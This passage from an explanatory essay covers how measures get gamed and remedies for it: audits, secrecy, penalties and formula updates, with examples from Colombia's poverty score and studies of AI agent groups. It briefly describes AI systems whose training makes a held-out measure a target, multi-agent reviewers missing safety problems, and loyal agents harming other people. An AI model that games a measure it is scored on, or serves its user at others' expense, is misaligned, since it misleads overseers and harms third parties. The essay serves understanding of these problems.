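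Agents can also fail together because they are too similar. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents that received the same warning kept avoiding the same road, so they all had slower journeys. Of the 240 people in the experiment, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that chose between services and left some capacity unused. Putting a different number in each agent's prompt, instead of the same number in all nine, reduced the waste.

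These failures would remain even if every agent cared equally about everyone. An agent can also be perfectly loyal to its user and still harm other people. If two users want the last appointment at a clinic, giving each a loyal agent does not remove the conflict.

### Audits, secrecy and penalties

Institutions use independent audits to catch gaming. Camacho and Conover's comparison with household surveys worked like an audit, and it was convincing because survey respondents had nothing to gain by lying. Searching the original data for suspicious patterns was less effective and found about 415,000 people whose families had almost the same answers as another family, only about a seventh of the three million whose scores were probably changed. Public scrutiny may have discouraged some manipulation, since the break at 47 was slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organizations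 or higher newspaper circulation.

An auditor of a welfare score could interview a random sample of people about their friendships and compare the answers with their phone logs. Developers could also commit to their measures before seeing any results and let someone else publish the results, which would prevent developers from reporting only results that happened to be favorable.

Hiding the measure can help too, as it did in Kenya, but people may work it out. Colombia kept the formula for its new 2003 questionnaire secret, yet Camacho and Conover cite research that found people manipulating the new system. Secrecy also makes it harder for people to challenge decisions about them. Another option is to keep updating the formula as people learn to game it. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, after three updates a standard formula still had more than twice the squared error of one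 that accounted for manipulation. When each update used only the latest data, the formula never settled.

Keeping a measure secret from the public doesn't hide it from an AI system trained on it. Developers can keep a separate measure out of training, like the physicians' criteria that revealed how medical training had made a model's answers worse. But if they keep choosing the version of the system that scores best on that measure, it becomes a target too.

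Penalties discourage manipulation. In the allowance example, Ben would hide 2 contacts instead of 8 if a penalty raised his c from 0.25 to 1. But a man who had really lost touch with 8 friends would have the same phone log as Ben did before the penalty, so an inspector who relied on the log might punish him for being lonely.

None of this would have helped the sepsis teams much, whose programmers were not trying to deceive anyone. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

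Remedies for gaming also do little to correct an error in the target itself. If auditors confirmed every call in a phone log, the log still wouldn't measure affection. Britain's liver scheme would have ignored every year of life after the fifth even if all its records had been honest.

In Colombia, better enforcement might have made one such error worse. The poverty score was designed to measure long-term living conditions, not sudden losses of income, so a family ruined by the 1999 recession could have answered every question truthfully and still scored above 47. An official who lowered that family's score would have falsified a record to help people who needed it. Camacho and Conover accept that the manipulation did good where it reached people in real need, although its link with close elections suggests that many officials had other reasons. Strict audits and penalties would have stopped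 officials from buying votes and also from quietly correcting the formula's mistakes.
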